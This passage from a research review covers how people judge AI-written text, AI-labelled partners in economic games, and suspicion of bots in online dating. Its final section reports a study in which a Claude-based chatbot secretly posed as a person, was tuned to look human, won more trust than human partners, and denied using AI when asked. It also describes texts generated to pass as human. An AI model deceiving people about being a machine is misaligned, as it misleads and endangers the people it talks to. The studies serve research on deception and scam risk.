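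A more likely explanation is that the study was too small and measured the wrong things. It had 26 participants, mostly science and engineering students. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated messages labelled as AI-assisted 0.3 points lower for clarity than those labelled as unassisted, but the true difference could be anywhere from 0.8 lower to 0.2 higher. Diamond acknowledges that a larger sample might reveal an effect. The study also didn't measure trust, and few people need proof that a friend is being sincere when asking for a film recommendation.

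### Mistaken cues for AI text

The suspicion penalty is more unfair because people are poor at telling which texts AI wrote. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), 4,600 participants read self-descriptions of the kind found in job, lodging and dating profiles, some written by people and others by language models of the GPT-3 generation. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly only 50% to 52% of the time. Accuracy was 51.6% when they were paid for correct answers and 51.2% when they were told after each answer whether they were right.

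The participants agreed with each other more often than they would have by guessing at random. They seem to have shared some ideas about how AI writes, and many of these were wrong.

| Feature of the text | What readers took it for | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical errors | AI | Human |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | Human |
| "I", "my" and family topics | Human | Neither |
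| Greater length, or a focus on past events | Human | Neither |

Readers gave even the good clues too little weight. Repetitive descriptions were 47% more likely to be AI-generated, but readers were only 8% more likely to attribute them to AI. Readers also misread grammatical errors, which made them 5% more likely to suspect AI, although descriptions with errors were 15% less likely to be AI-generated. A simple rule that flagged only descriptions other people had marked as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. Readers could have used the same information, but their mistaken ideas about AI writing cancelled out its benefit.

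In three follow-up experiments, readers judged 48% of the real people's descriptions to be AI-generated, the same percentage as for ordinary AI text. Their suspicions were therefore no better than random guessing. If 5% of profiles were AI-generated, 95% of the profiles such readers suspected would be human.

People who make grammatical errors, use long words or describe a job instead of a family are more likely to be wrongly suspected of using AI, and people writing in a second language may be especially at risk. In the earlier Airbnb study, humans wrote every profile, but readers in different samples tended to suspect the same ones. Some took lists of facts as a sign of AI and personal details as a sign of a human. Readers in the 2023 experiments agreed only weakly, though, so someone suspected by one reader often won't be suspected by another.

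Software can also learn what people expect of human writing. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which descriptions readers would call human, then used them to produce AI texts with the features readers associate with human writing. Readers judged these texts to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for descriptions by actual people. This didn't require a more intelligent model, since features such as a mention of family are easy to include. If a fifth of all profiles were AI texts of this kind, a suspected profile would be more likely to be human (about 85%) than one chosen at random (80%).

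These particular clues are probably out of date, since current models write much less nonsense. But people still overlook clues, and they missed most of them in Zhao and colleagues' tests of GPT-5. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman propose giving AI text a recognisable "accent", as Ivarsson and Lindwall proposed clearly synthetic voices for telephone bots. This would protect human writers only if dishonest users of AI couldn't remove the accent.

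### Using AI and being suspected of it

Many messaging programs suggest short replies that the user can send with a tap. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue in a chat program, and gave randomly chosen participants suggested replies from Google's system. Participants could not see whether their partner had this feature, so any difference in how people with access came across had to come from the messages they sent. This let the researchers estimate the effect of using the replies. Afterwards, participants also said how often they believed their partner had used suggested replies.

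The more someone thought that their partner had used suggested replies, the less cooperative and friendly and the more domineering the partner seemed, even after the researchers controlled for actual use. But actual use made partners seem more cooperative and feel closer. Beliefs about who was using the replies correlated only weakly (0.22) with actual use, so people could be judged more harshly for suggestions they hadn't used, or benefit from using them without anyone noticing.

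Only the evidence for the benefit of actual use comes from random assignment, and the estimated size of that benefit is imprecise; the penalty for suspected use is a correlation. A second experiment, with 291 pairs, suggests why actual use mattered. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive ones did, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested messages. Suggested replies seem to affect relationships mainly through the words people send.

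Newer models can also make their users seem more trustworthy. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 802 British readers 20 pence at a time to share with the writer of a paragraph of political opinion. Any money sent was to triple, and the writer could return some of it, so sending more showed trust. Readers sent an average of 1.56 pence more when AI had written the paragraph on the writer's behalf. The difference was 2.49 pence where AI had most changed the impression the writer made, and 0.58 pence where it had changed that impression little. In the main study, other readers who didn't know about the AI had found such paragraphs clearer and more informative, and had thought their writers better educated.

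In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (November 2026), Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues found almost no difference in trust between human-written posts and AI rewrites of them. They took six real posts from before 2020 and had two AI models rewrite them under four instructions. The 214 participants who rated the posts were told nothing about AI. On a five-point scale, average trust was only 0.016 points higher for the rewritten posts than for the originals, and any true difference in either direction is probably smaller than about an eighth of a point. The rewriting mostly changed length and layout, so this result fits with the small advantage that Röttger and colleagues found where AI had changed little.

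The participants then said whether they thought each post was entirely human-written. Joos and colleagues describe the answers as close to chance, because 49% were correct. Participants had some ability to tell the posts apart, but the 49% understates it because "don't know" counted as a failure and three quarters of the posts were rewritten ones. They identified 43% of the rewritten posts as involving AI but also suspected 22% of the originals, all written before ChatGPT existed. Telling the model not to sound like AI didn't help. Participants flagged 45% of those posts, compared with 39% of the posts the model was simply told to refine.

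The suspicions did not lower average trust, perhaps because the researchers asked about AI only after the trust ratings. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI tended to rate the rewritten posts lower. But the correlation was weak, and participants described their judgments this way after the questions about authorship had made them think about AI.

### When readers think of AI at all

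Zhu and Molnar compared how readers judge the sender of a message when they know that AI wrote it, when they know that AI might have written it, and when nobody mentions AI. In their experiment, 647 Americans read an email from "Alex", who was thanking a friend, applying for a job as a nanny or an analyst, or giving a colleague feedback. ChatGPT had written all the emails, with minor edits. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score with an average of about zero.

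| What participants heard about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or AI wrote it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

Readers who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as kindly as those who believed that Alex had written every word. They evidently weren't applying a general discount for AI, although 46% of the participants had used it for a message of their own in the previous two weeks. Raising the possibility cost Alex 0.26 points, about a fifth of the penalty for certain AI use. If *p* is the chance that readers gave to AI, and their impression was a simple average weighted by the odds, then

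0.13 = (1 − *p*) × 0.39 + *p* × (−0.94),

which makes *p* about 19%.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that the mere possibility of AI writing does harm. It seems to conflict with the Airbnb result, where hosts who seemed human lost no trust. The number of people being judged may explain the difference. Airbnb participants could suspect some of the ten hosts and not others, while here Alex was the only person to suspect. If so, a job applicant compared with many others might avoid a loss of trust that a stranger sending a single email would suffer. The instruction also raised doubt about Alex's email in particular, so the study measured something between spillover distrust and specific suspicion.

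What readers had been told explains much of the disagreement among these studies. Readers did not penalize AI text when nobody mentioned AI, penalized it modestly when told that AI might have been used, and usually penalized it heavily when a label or the researchers confirmed it. Trust may fall further when people see AI-mediated and unaltered material together. Joos and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch in which AI-mediated video lowered trust, most strongly when people saw it alongside unaltered video.

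Familiarity with AI has not removed the penalty. In 2019 the researchers had to show a video to explain what an AI profile writer was. By late 2024 nearly half of Zhu and Molnar's participants were using AI for their own messages, but they still judged Alex much more harshly when AI use was confirmed. They also thought that only 34% of the people close to them had ever used AI for a message. If they come to expect it more often, doubts about whether a message was written with AI will do more harm, unless they also stop minding.

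The effect of higher stakes is mostly unknown. Khadpe and colleagues used imaginary situations, as did Zhu and Molnar. The Airbnb participants never booked a room, and the readers who risked real money had only 20 pence. Doubt about AI seemed to matter somewhat more in the nanny application than in the analyst's cover letter, with implied chances of 24% and 14%, but each combination of email and instruction had only about 40 people.

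Labels may also affect people whose content is unlabelled. Joos and colleagues cite work by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) in which labelling some content as AI-generated made the unlabelled content nearby seem more authentic. This would help people who use AI without a label just as much as people who write for themselves.

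## Economic games with partners who may be machines

Economists measure trust with games played for small sums of money. Unlike most readers in the profile and message experiments, players lose money if they trust the wrong partner.

In the trust game, a sender decides whether to give money to a receiver who may keep it. In a simple version, both players start with 5 units. The sender can keep all 5 or send 2, which the experimenter triples to 6. The receiver then returns as much of the 6 as they like. If the receiver returns 3, the sender finishes with 6 units and the receiver with 8. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender finishes with 3 and the receiver with 11.

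In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 5 units each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Players may defect against a machine because they fear it will defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and are willing to exploit it. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. People may therefore exploit someone they mistake for a machine, as well as avoid them.

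### Human players labelled as AI

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured what people lose when others take them for machines. They had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three. Every player was human, but each player's screen labeled the two opponents "Human" or "AI" at random. Players never saw their own label.

In each round, the group had 12 points to divide. Any two players who agreed on a division and held to it for ten seconds could impose it on the third, or all three could agree. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of the round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each player received the earnings from one random round.

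In groups with both labels, AI-labelled players earned an average of £0.725 per round and Human-labelled players £0.879, a gap of about 18%. AI-labelled players took part in the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for Human-labelled players. When they took part, they received an average of £0.873, while Human-labelled players received £0.996. These worse terms explain 71% of the gap, and exclusion the other 29%. In an earlier experiment with the same bargaining structure, which Godazgar and colleagues cite, women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out.

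The difference appeared as soon as bargaining began. Human-labelled players with one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the "Human" and 2.4 to the "AI". AI-labelled players, who did not know how they appeared to others, made similar offers of 3.2 and 2.6 points. Even when all three players accepted a deal, those labelled AI got about 12 pence less. The gap showed no clear sign of narrowing over the ten rounds.

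Earnings in the four kinds of group show where the money went. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Group | Human-labelled players | AI-labelled players | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "Human" | £0.805 | – | £0.805 |
| Two "Human", one "AI" | £0.882 | £0.659 | £0.808 |
| One "Human", two "AI" | £0.873 | £0.756 | £0.795 |
| Three "AI" | – | £0.768 | £0.768 |

A lone AI-labelled player earned about 15 pence less than a player in an all-Human group, while the two Human-labelled partners each earned about 8 pence more. The label barely changed the group's total earnings, and mostly moved money from the person labelled AI to the two labelled Human.

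In the all-AI groups, where every player believed both opponents were machines, earnings were only 3.7 pence (about 5%) lower than in the all-Human groups. The data are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from zero to about 7 pence. Similarly, in the Airbnb experiments, AI authorship did not count against hosts when every host supposedly used it. In both cases, people did worse mainly when others could compare them with someone who seemed more human.

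The bargaining experiment is good evidence of what people lose when others are wrongly sure they are machines, but it doesn't show what they lose when others only suspect it. Players had little reason to wonder who was human, because they saw the labels on screen, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not recall them afterwards. Only 9.2% of the remaining players said at the end that they had doubted whether their AI-labelled opponents were really AI. The labels were assigned at random, so the gap can't be due to AI-labelled players bargaining badly or meeting unusually wary partners.

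The players also couldn't defend themselves, because they could communicate only by proposing and agreeing to divisions, and they didn't know they had anything to deny. On the Indian helpline, by contrast, many suspicious clients relented after a counsellor reassured them.

Godazgar and colleagues described the supposed AI in two ways. They told some groups that their opponents might include independent AI agents, and others that some players might have handed their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 per round with the first description and £0.148 with the second, though a modest difference remains possible. Players were ungenerous even when they thought a person would receive the money. Someone wrongly suspected of letting a chatbot negotiate for them might therefore lose about as much as someone wrongly taken for a bot.

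### Open and hidden use of AI

In a 2019 experiment, well before ChatGPT, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and gave them true or false information about which it was, as Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. Bots were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when players learned they were bots. Because players were always told, sometimes falsely, which kind of partner they had, the experiment couldn't show how people behave when they know only that a partner might be a machine.

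Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of uncertainty in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games and the rest tried to tell human decisions from AI ones. In each pair of players, an early 2023 version of ChatGPT could make the decision for one player, who still received the money.

In some groups the use of ChatGPT was open, and the partner made two decisions, one in case the player chose personally and one in case ChatGPT did. In other groups players could secretly delegate to ChatGPT, and the partner made a single decision without knowing whether the player or ChatGPT was choosing.

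The trust game and prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs given above. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they cooperate, but one who cooperates alone does badly. In the coordination game, players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 10 units, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. The table compares decisions when players knew whether a human or ChatGPT was choosing for the other side.

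| Decision | Facing a human | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Smallest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

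The earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), put the resulting loss in expected payoffs at 6% on average, ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. This figure covers only the human decisions. ChatGPT's choices were often generous, and it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so average payoffs in those two games rose when it took part. Neither previous experience with ChatGPT nor letting players personalise the AI to reflect their own preferences significantly reduced the loss.

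When ChatGPT's use was hidden, the penalty disappeared. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the decisions into an index, with higher values for choices that are better for the players' payoffs. It averaged 0.69 when players knew they faced a human, 0.65 when they knew they faced ChatGPT, and 0.71 when they didn't know which they faced. In every game, players treated an unknown partner much as others treated a known human. The samples were large enough to make a true fall of more than about 0.01 unlikely.

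The players expected others to delegate often, and 41% of the decisions in the hidden condition did go to ChatGPT. In the groups where delegation was disclosed, players scored 0.71 towards people who decided for themselves and 0.63 towards ChatGPT. Players in the hidden condition would have scored about 0.68 if they had weighted these two scores by how often each kind of decision occurred. They scored 0.71, as though the possibility of AI made no difference.

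This is some of the best evidence against spillover distrust, but the experiment had no group without AI. Players in every group knew that ChatGPT was taking part. If its presence makes people a little less trusting even towards partners they know to be human, trust would be equally reduced on both sides of the comparison, which would hide the loss. The experiment therefore shows only that once people know machines are around, not knowing which partners are machines does no additional harm.

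The result may also not carry over to settings where hidden machines steal. ChatGPT was standing in for a real participant, and players had no particular reason to fear that it would take their money. Human receivers returned an average of 2.55 units to a sender who had given up 2, a gain of only 0.55. If some receivers were bots that returned nothing, senders would lose money on average once those bots made up more than about 22% of receivers. Players who knew of such bots might have stopped sending.

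Hiding an AI's aims did make a market for expert services work less well. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), consumers had a problem that might be large or small, and only the expert knew which. The expert could overcharge or sell a cheap treatment that didn't work. Some experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its aims, such as maximising profit or maximising the total benefit to both sides. When consumers could see these aims, they favoured experts whose AI served both sides, and the market did better than one with only humans. When the aims were hidden, the gains disappeared. Consumers had lost a useful way to choose between experts, which can happen even if they trust people no less than before.

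### Choosing between people and hidden bots

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a trust game with 975 people in which the sender, called the selector, could choose between two candidates, unlike the sender in the game above. Before choosing, the selector could put one question to both candidates. The selector could then keep 10 points or give them to one candidate. If given, the points tripled to 30, and the candidate decided how many to return.

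Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots run by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Players were anonymous and faced a new combination of partners each round, so they could learn what candidates were like in general but couldn't build a relationship with any one of them.

The first study compared 15 all-human groups with 15 mixed groups in which participants were not told who was a bot. The bots were much better partners, returning 19.1 points on average compared with 11.4 for humans. Their messages were also more than twice as long, so selectors who always chose the candidate with the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds where one was available. But selectors overlooked this clue, choosing humans in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%.

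In the mixed groups, selectors expected 12.8 points from human candidates, who returned 1.4 fewer, and 13.7 from bots, which returned 5.4 more. Jiang and colleagues fitted a learning model to these expectations and concluded that selectors had attributed some of the bots' high returns to humans and some of the humans' low returns to bots.

This is the reverse of spillover distrust, because the hidden bots made people look better than they were. Selectors expected the same 12.8 points from human candidates in the all-human groups, so mixing in bots did not lower their opinion of humans. But these bots were unusually generous. If they had been less generous than people, the same confusion would presumably have made the humans look worse, though none of the three studies tested that.

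Selectors' choices are less clear evidence than their expectations. A human candidate's chance of being picked was 46% in the all-human groups and 44% in the mixed ones. These results are consistent with no true difference, but also with a true drop of six or seven percentage points. Selectors also kept their points in about 14% of rounds in the mixed groups, compared with 7% in the all-human groups. With so few groups, this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, suspicion is one possible cause, but selectors in the mixed groups also read different messages.

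After the game, 83% of participants in the mixed groups said that at least one player in their group had been a bot. In the all-human groups, 55% wrongly said the same. Trust in the all-human groups was still very high. Selectors invested in 93% of rounds and expected slightly more from candidates than they received. But the researchers asked about bots only at the end, and some players may not have thought about them until then.

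In the second study, all participants knew that some candidates might be bots, and in half the groups icons showed which ones were. Selectors who saw the icons at first favoured humans, choosing them in 53% of the first two rounds and bots in 36%. They didn't expect bots to return less, so they apparently just disliked dealing with machines. By the second half of the game they had learned how much the bots returned, and chose them in 54% of rounds and humans in 39%. AI-labelled players in the bargaining game never caught up, perhaps because they were actually people and behaved no better than people usually do.

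The third study extended the game from 10 rounds to 18. Without icons, selectors chose humans less often in the second half and kept their points more often. Selectors whose guesses about candidates were least accurate were also the most likely to stop investing. This could be an early sign of people giving up on everyone because they can't tell whom to trust, but no all-human group played 18 rounds for comparison. In the first study, selectors in all-human groups also became less willing to choose candidates as the game went on. Human candidates often promised more than they returned, so selectors had reason to become warier even without bots.

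### Changing the odds of meeting a machine

Few experiments seem to have varied the stated chance of meeting a bot and then measured trust in human partners. The closest one is more than thirty years old and was about a different question.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied why people cooperate in a repeated game when defecting always earns more in the last round. One theory was that selfish players cooperate early to build a reputation, provided they think their partner might reward cooperation. To vary this belief, they gave players either a 50% or a 0.1% chance of playing ten rounds against a computer. The computer cooperated in the first round and then copied the player's previous move.

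Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, summarise results showing that cooperation was highest when the chance of meeting the computer was 50%. When the chance was 0.1%, cooperation was about the same as in games without computers. A substantial chance of meeting the computer made people more cooperative because this computer rewarded cooperation.

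The experiment didn't measure trust in humans separately. In the 50% condition, half the partners really were computers that returned every act of cooperation, which would have raised cooperation in later rounds whatever players thought of people. Still, the experiment suggests that the effect of possible machines depends on what people expect those machines to do. The trust threshold assumed harmful bots, Andreoni and Miller used a helpful one, and the hidden ChatGPT in Dvorak and colleagues' games was somewhere in between. Players in these experiments were never warned that a hidden machine might rob them, though spillover distrust would make most sense in that case.

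People who doubt that their partner is human can appear more trusting. Eckel and Wilson (2006), in *Internet cautions*, matched people in two distant laboratories for a trust game over the internet and examined whether they believed that the other player existed. Those who didn't believe it trusted too much, because they were trusting the experimenter. Someone who thinks the "partner" is part of a university's software may reasonably expect to get their money back. On the open internet, there is no experimenter behind the stranger, so the same doubt could reduce trust. Steady trust in laboratory games may therefore understate the harm that doubt does elsewhere.

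### Conditions that shrink the penalty

People don't always treat a partner worse when they know it is a machine. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one simple computer program in each group and found that labelling the program as a machine made no detectable difference. In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among the four. Contributors got back only 0.375 of each token they put in, so each player earned more by keeping everything, although the group earned most if everyone gave everything.

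Some groups believed that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. In both cases it was a program following the same set of strategies, and players saw only the group's total contribution. The 236 participants gave about the same amount under both labels, and any difference is unlikely to exceed 5 tokens. The label also made no clear difference when participants later played a prisoner's dilemma with a member of the same group. Nearly a fifth of participants said they had at some point doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not change the results.

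This experiment is also relevant to spillover distrust, since anyone who gave less because of the AI would also have left two human members with less money. People evidently didn't punish the whole group for containing one machine. But they knew exactly how many machines there were and couldn't single out the AI. In the bargaining game they could, and they offered it less. An AI label may therefore do most of its harm where people can treat a particular person worse without affecting anyone else.

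What people expect of the group also matters, as does how the machine behaves. Godazgar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Makovi and colleagues, which found that trust in groups of humans and machines depends on whether people think there is a consensus in favour of cooperating. They also cite work by Wang and colleagues (2026), in which AI players overcame the penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or sacrificed their own interests for the other player's. Self-sacrifice may have failed because people felt free to exploit a partner who always gave in.

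Conversation may help cooperation even more. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew it. Without conversation, they cooperated in 49% of rounds. When they could chat with the AI before a game, they cooperated in 84%, and chatting again before every round raised this by less than one percentage point.

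When people chatted before every round, those playing with the AI cooperated about 8 percentage points more than those playing with a human. The difference was of borderline statistical significance and had faded by the last three games. No group played with humans without chatting, so the experiment doesn't show how large the penalty for AI partners was without chat or how much of it chat removed.

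Players' most common strategy with a human was also to cooperate at first and then copy the partner's last move, whereas with the AI it was to cooperate whatever the AI did. There was so little defection with the AI, however, that the researchers could not cleanly separate these strategies. The AI nearly always cooperated at the start and rarely defected first, so players had little reason to retaliate.

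If conversation can raise cooperation with a known machine to the human level, it may also help a person who is mistaken for a machine. The success of reassurance on the helpline is consistent with this, but none of these games tested whether a human wrongly labeled as AI could overcome the label by talking. The AI was also a very reliable partner, and a suspected person who broke a promise might not overcome suspicion as easily.

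## Online dating

People who meet through a dating app often exchange messages for days or weeks before they see each other. By then they may care a good deal about someone they have never confirmed is real. If they are wrong, they can lose far more than the small sums at stake in a trust game. Americans filed over 70,000 romance scam reports with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025, with losses of $1.47 billion, according to *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams* (Shiel, 2026). That is about $21,000 per report, though some of these scams began outside dating apps.

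A dater decides whether to trust a match many times, with more at stake each time, rather than just once as in the simple model of trust. Answering a first message risks little, so it can make sense even if a third of matches are fake, but sending a match one's savings may not make sense even if the chance of fraud is only 1%. Romance scammers exploit this sequence by asking for nothing at first. The dater gets to know the match while a mistake would do little harm, and may no longer want to doubt them by the time they ask for money.

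### Bots, human scammers and daters who use AI

A dater who suspects that a match "isn't real" may mean that it is a bot or a criminal using someone else's photographs. The match may also be a real single person who lets a chatbot do the flirting, which Fike (2026) covers in *'Chatfishing' Is Becoming a Thing on Dating Apps*. A bot or a scammer can take the dater's savings, whereas a real person who uses a chatbot may only be less witty in person than in messages.

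People still carry out much romance fraud, though they now use AI. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, almost entirely by text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish, translate or draft messages. None described software that automated the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper, though this may have changed as AI prices have fallen.

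Victims who accuse a scammer on a dating app of being a bot are usually wrong, because the scammer is usually a person, but they are right to sense danger. Proof that the match is human would make things worse, because it would ease the victim's suspicion while the fraud continued.

Genuine daters use AI tools too. In a February 2026 survey of 1,008 American singles by the matchmaking company Arrows, described in VICE's *AI Flirting or Digital Catfishing?*, 54% had used AI for some part of dating. Some daters also enhance their photographs with AI. One app user quoted in CBS News' *In the cutthroat world of online dating, men use AI* calls the changes to his own pictures "very subtle".

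### What surveys of daters measure

In August 2026 the Harris Poll surveyed 892 single American adults, including 649 who had used dating apps. *Survey finds most online daters have suspected a match was not real* (2026) reports that 74% of the online daters had suspected that a match was not a real person. In a survey by the security company Norton, covered in Scoop's *Made For Love?*, 39% of current users said they came across suspicious profiles at least once a week. IT Brief UK's *AI deepfakes erode trust and reshape UK dating apps* (2026) reports that 84% of 2,000 British users polled said AI content had made it harder to trust people or date successfully, up from 64% in 2025.

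The companies that commissioned these surveys benefit when people worry about fake profiles. World, which commissioned the Harris survey, promotes technology for verifying that internet users are human, and Sumsub, which commissioned the British one, sells identity checks. The questions are also broad. Someone who had a bad year of dates could agree with Sumsub's statement without ever doubting a genuine match. Biometric Update's *Online dating at risk as romance scams deepfakes infiltrate platforms* cites research in which 61% of British users had at least one match who turned out to be a catfish (someone using a false identity), a scammer or a bot, or whom they strongly suspected of being one. That figure includes both proven frauds and any mistaken suspicions about real people.

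Independent surveys offer less detail. Pew Research Center's *The experiences of U.S. online daters* (2023) found that users were twice as likely to say companies did a bad job of removing bots and fake accounts as a good one. Users can think this of companies and still trust the people they talk to. SSRS's *The Public and Online Dating 2026 Topline* (2026) shows that 6% of American adults were using a dating site or app, compared with 7% in each of the two previous years, a difference that could easily be chance. If suspicion has grown as fast as the Sumsub figures suggest, it has not yet driven large numbers of people off the apps, though they may be staying and trusting each other less.

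Daters also had reason to be wary long before chatbots. In a letter to Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and many other dating apps, US senators Hassan and Blackburn cite a 2019 FTC complaint alleging that up to 30% of new Match.com members between 2013 and mid-2018 were scammers. A rise in suspicion today could partly be a delayed response to these earlier scams.

The share of fake accounts on an app can also understate how often daters meet them. *Congressional probe faults Match Group* (Greig, 2026) describes a report by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, which found that nearly 1.5 million scammers and other bad actors matched with legitimate users of Tinder and Hinge in the first nine months of 2025. The committee also found that Tinder tended to give bad actors' profiles more exposure than those of ordinary users, and that Match Group knew this. If, for example, 2% of accounts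 are fake and the app shows each of them five times as often as a genuine one, about 9% of the profiles a dater sees will be fake, and the dater should use that figure as the base rate. Match Group says the committee's report mischaracterises its safety work.

None of these figures measures how much trust genuine daters have lost in each other, and the evidence on that is anecdotal. A widow who lost thousands of dollars to a man she met on Tinder told the committee's investigators that afterwards "you question every conversation, every promise you believed". Her distrust may well extend to honest men, but it came from being defrauded, probably by a person, so it is not evidence of spillover distrust.

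### Profiles and messages that seem AI-written

Few experiments have tested AI-written dating profiles, despite the amount of commentary about them. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) briefly mentions online dating as one of the settings where researchers have found the replicant effect, in which people trust a writer less when they suspect the writer used AI. The effect could be stronger in dating than among Airbnb hosts. A guest mainly wants a clean room, but a dater reads a profile partly to learn how someone thinks and jokes, and a profile written by a chatbot shows little of either.

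Arrows tested dating profiles without telling people who had written them, and the AI-written ones attracted more interest than the human-written ones (36% compared with 24%), according to VICE. Yet one in five singles in the same survey said they had stopped replying to someone without explanation because they suspected AI use. Daters may therefore like AI writing when they don't notice it but punish people they suspect of using it. Hohenstein and colleagues found a similar pattern with suggested replies. Using them made people seem friendlier to their partners, but being suspected of using them made people seem worse. Interest in a profile is a weak measure, however, because it doesn't show whether people would trust the writer or agree to meet.

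The one-in-five figure is the best available indication that real daters lose matches to suspicion of AI. It doesn't measure how many of the people ghosted had used AI, but a rough estimate is possible. In Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman's experiments, which included dating profiles, readers' suspicions were no more accurate than chance. If that also holds on the apps, and 54% of singles use AI, then 46% of the people ghosted for using it had never done so. The share who had written the suspected message themselves would be higher, because many AI users only get help with their profiles. Daters who have chatted for a week may judge better than those readers did, so this estimate could overstate how often they are wrong.

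The Arrows survey also found that AI users reported 107% more first dates in the previous year than other singles. People who are keen to meet someone probably both go on more dates and try more tools, so this difference does not show that AI got them the dates.

Match Group surveyed about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39 in April and May 2026 for *AI is everywhere romance is still off limits*. Roughly 64% said AI helped them build a stronger profile, start conversations and keep them going, but 47% viewed AI negatively in romantic relationships, according to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026). Some people presumably gave both answers, and they may see their own AI use as help with wording but a match's as insincere.

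### A week with a human and a machine

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI posing as a person could win someone's trust over several days. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes each per day. One partner was a person and the other, without the volunteers' knowledge, was software built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed a week-long plan adapted from real scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

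The researchers had to make the AI less perfect before it could pass for a person. Their program broke long replies into short messages, added typing errors, waited before answering and went offline at night. It also summarised each day's conversation so the AI would remember it, and sometimes sent the first message after a long silence.

At the end of the week, participants filled in standard questionnaires about each partner. They trusted the AI more overall, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. Its advantage in reliability was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About 10 of the 22 participants (46%) did so for the AI, compared with about 4 (18%)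 for the human.

The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, not professional scammers. They chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, so they may have been less attentive than someone who hoped for a relationship or feared a beating. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle game, which could explain some of the gap in installations. The study is stronger evidence that an AI can gain people's trust for a week than that it does so better than a motivated human.

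Some participants briefly doubted the AI during the week, usually because it seemed to know so much. One wondered about its "nice and caring" answers and asked whether it was using AI to reply. It said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When the AI forgot someone's name or introduced itself a second time, it apologized for being forgetful, and participants accepted the apology.

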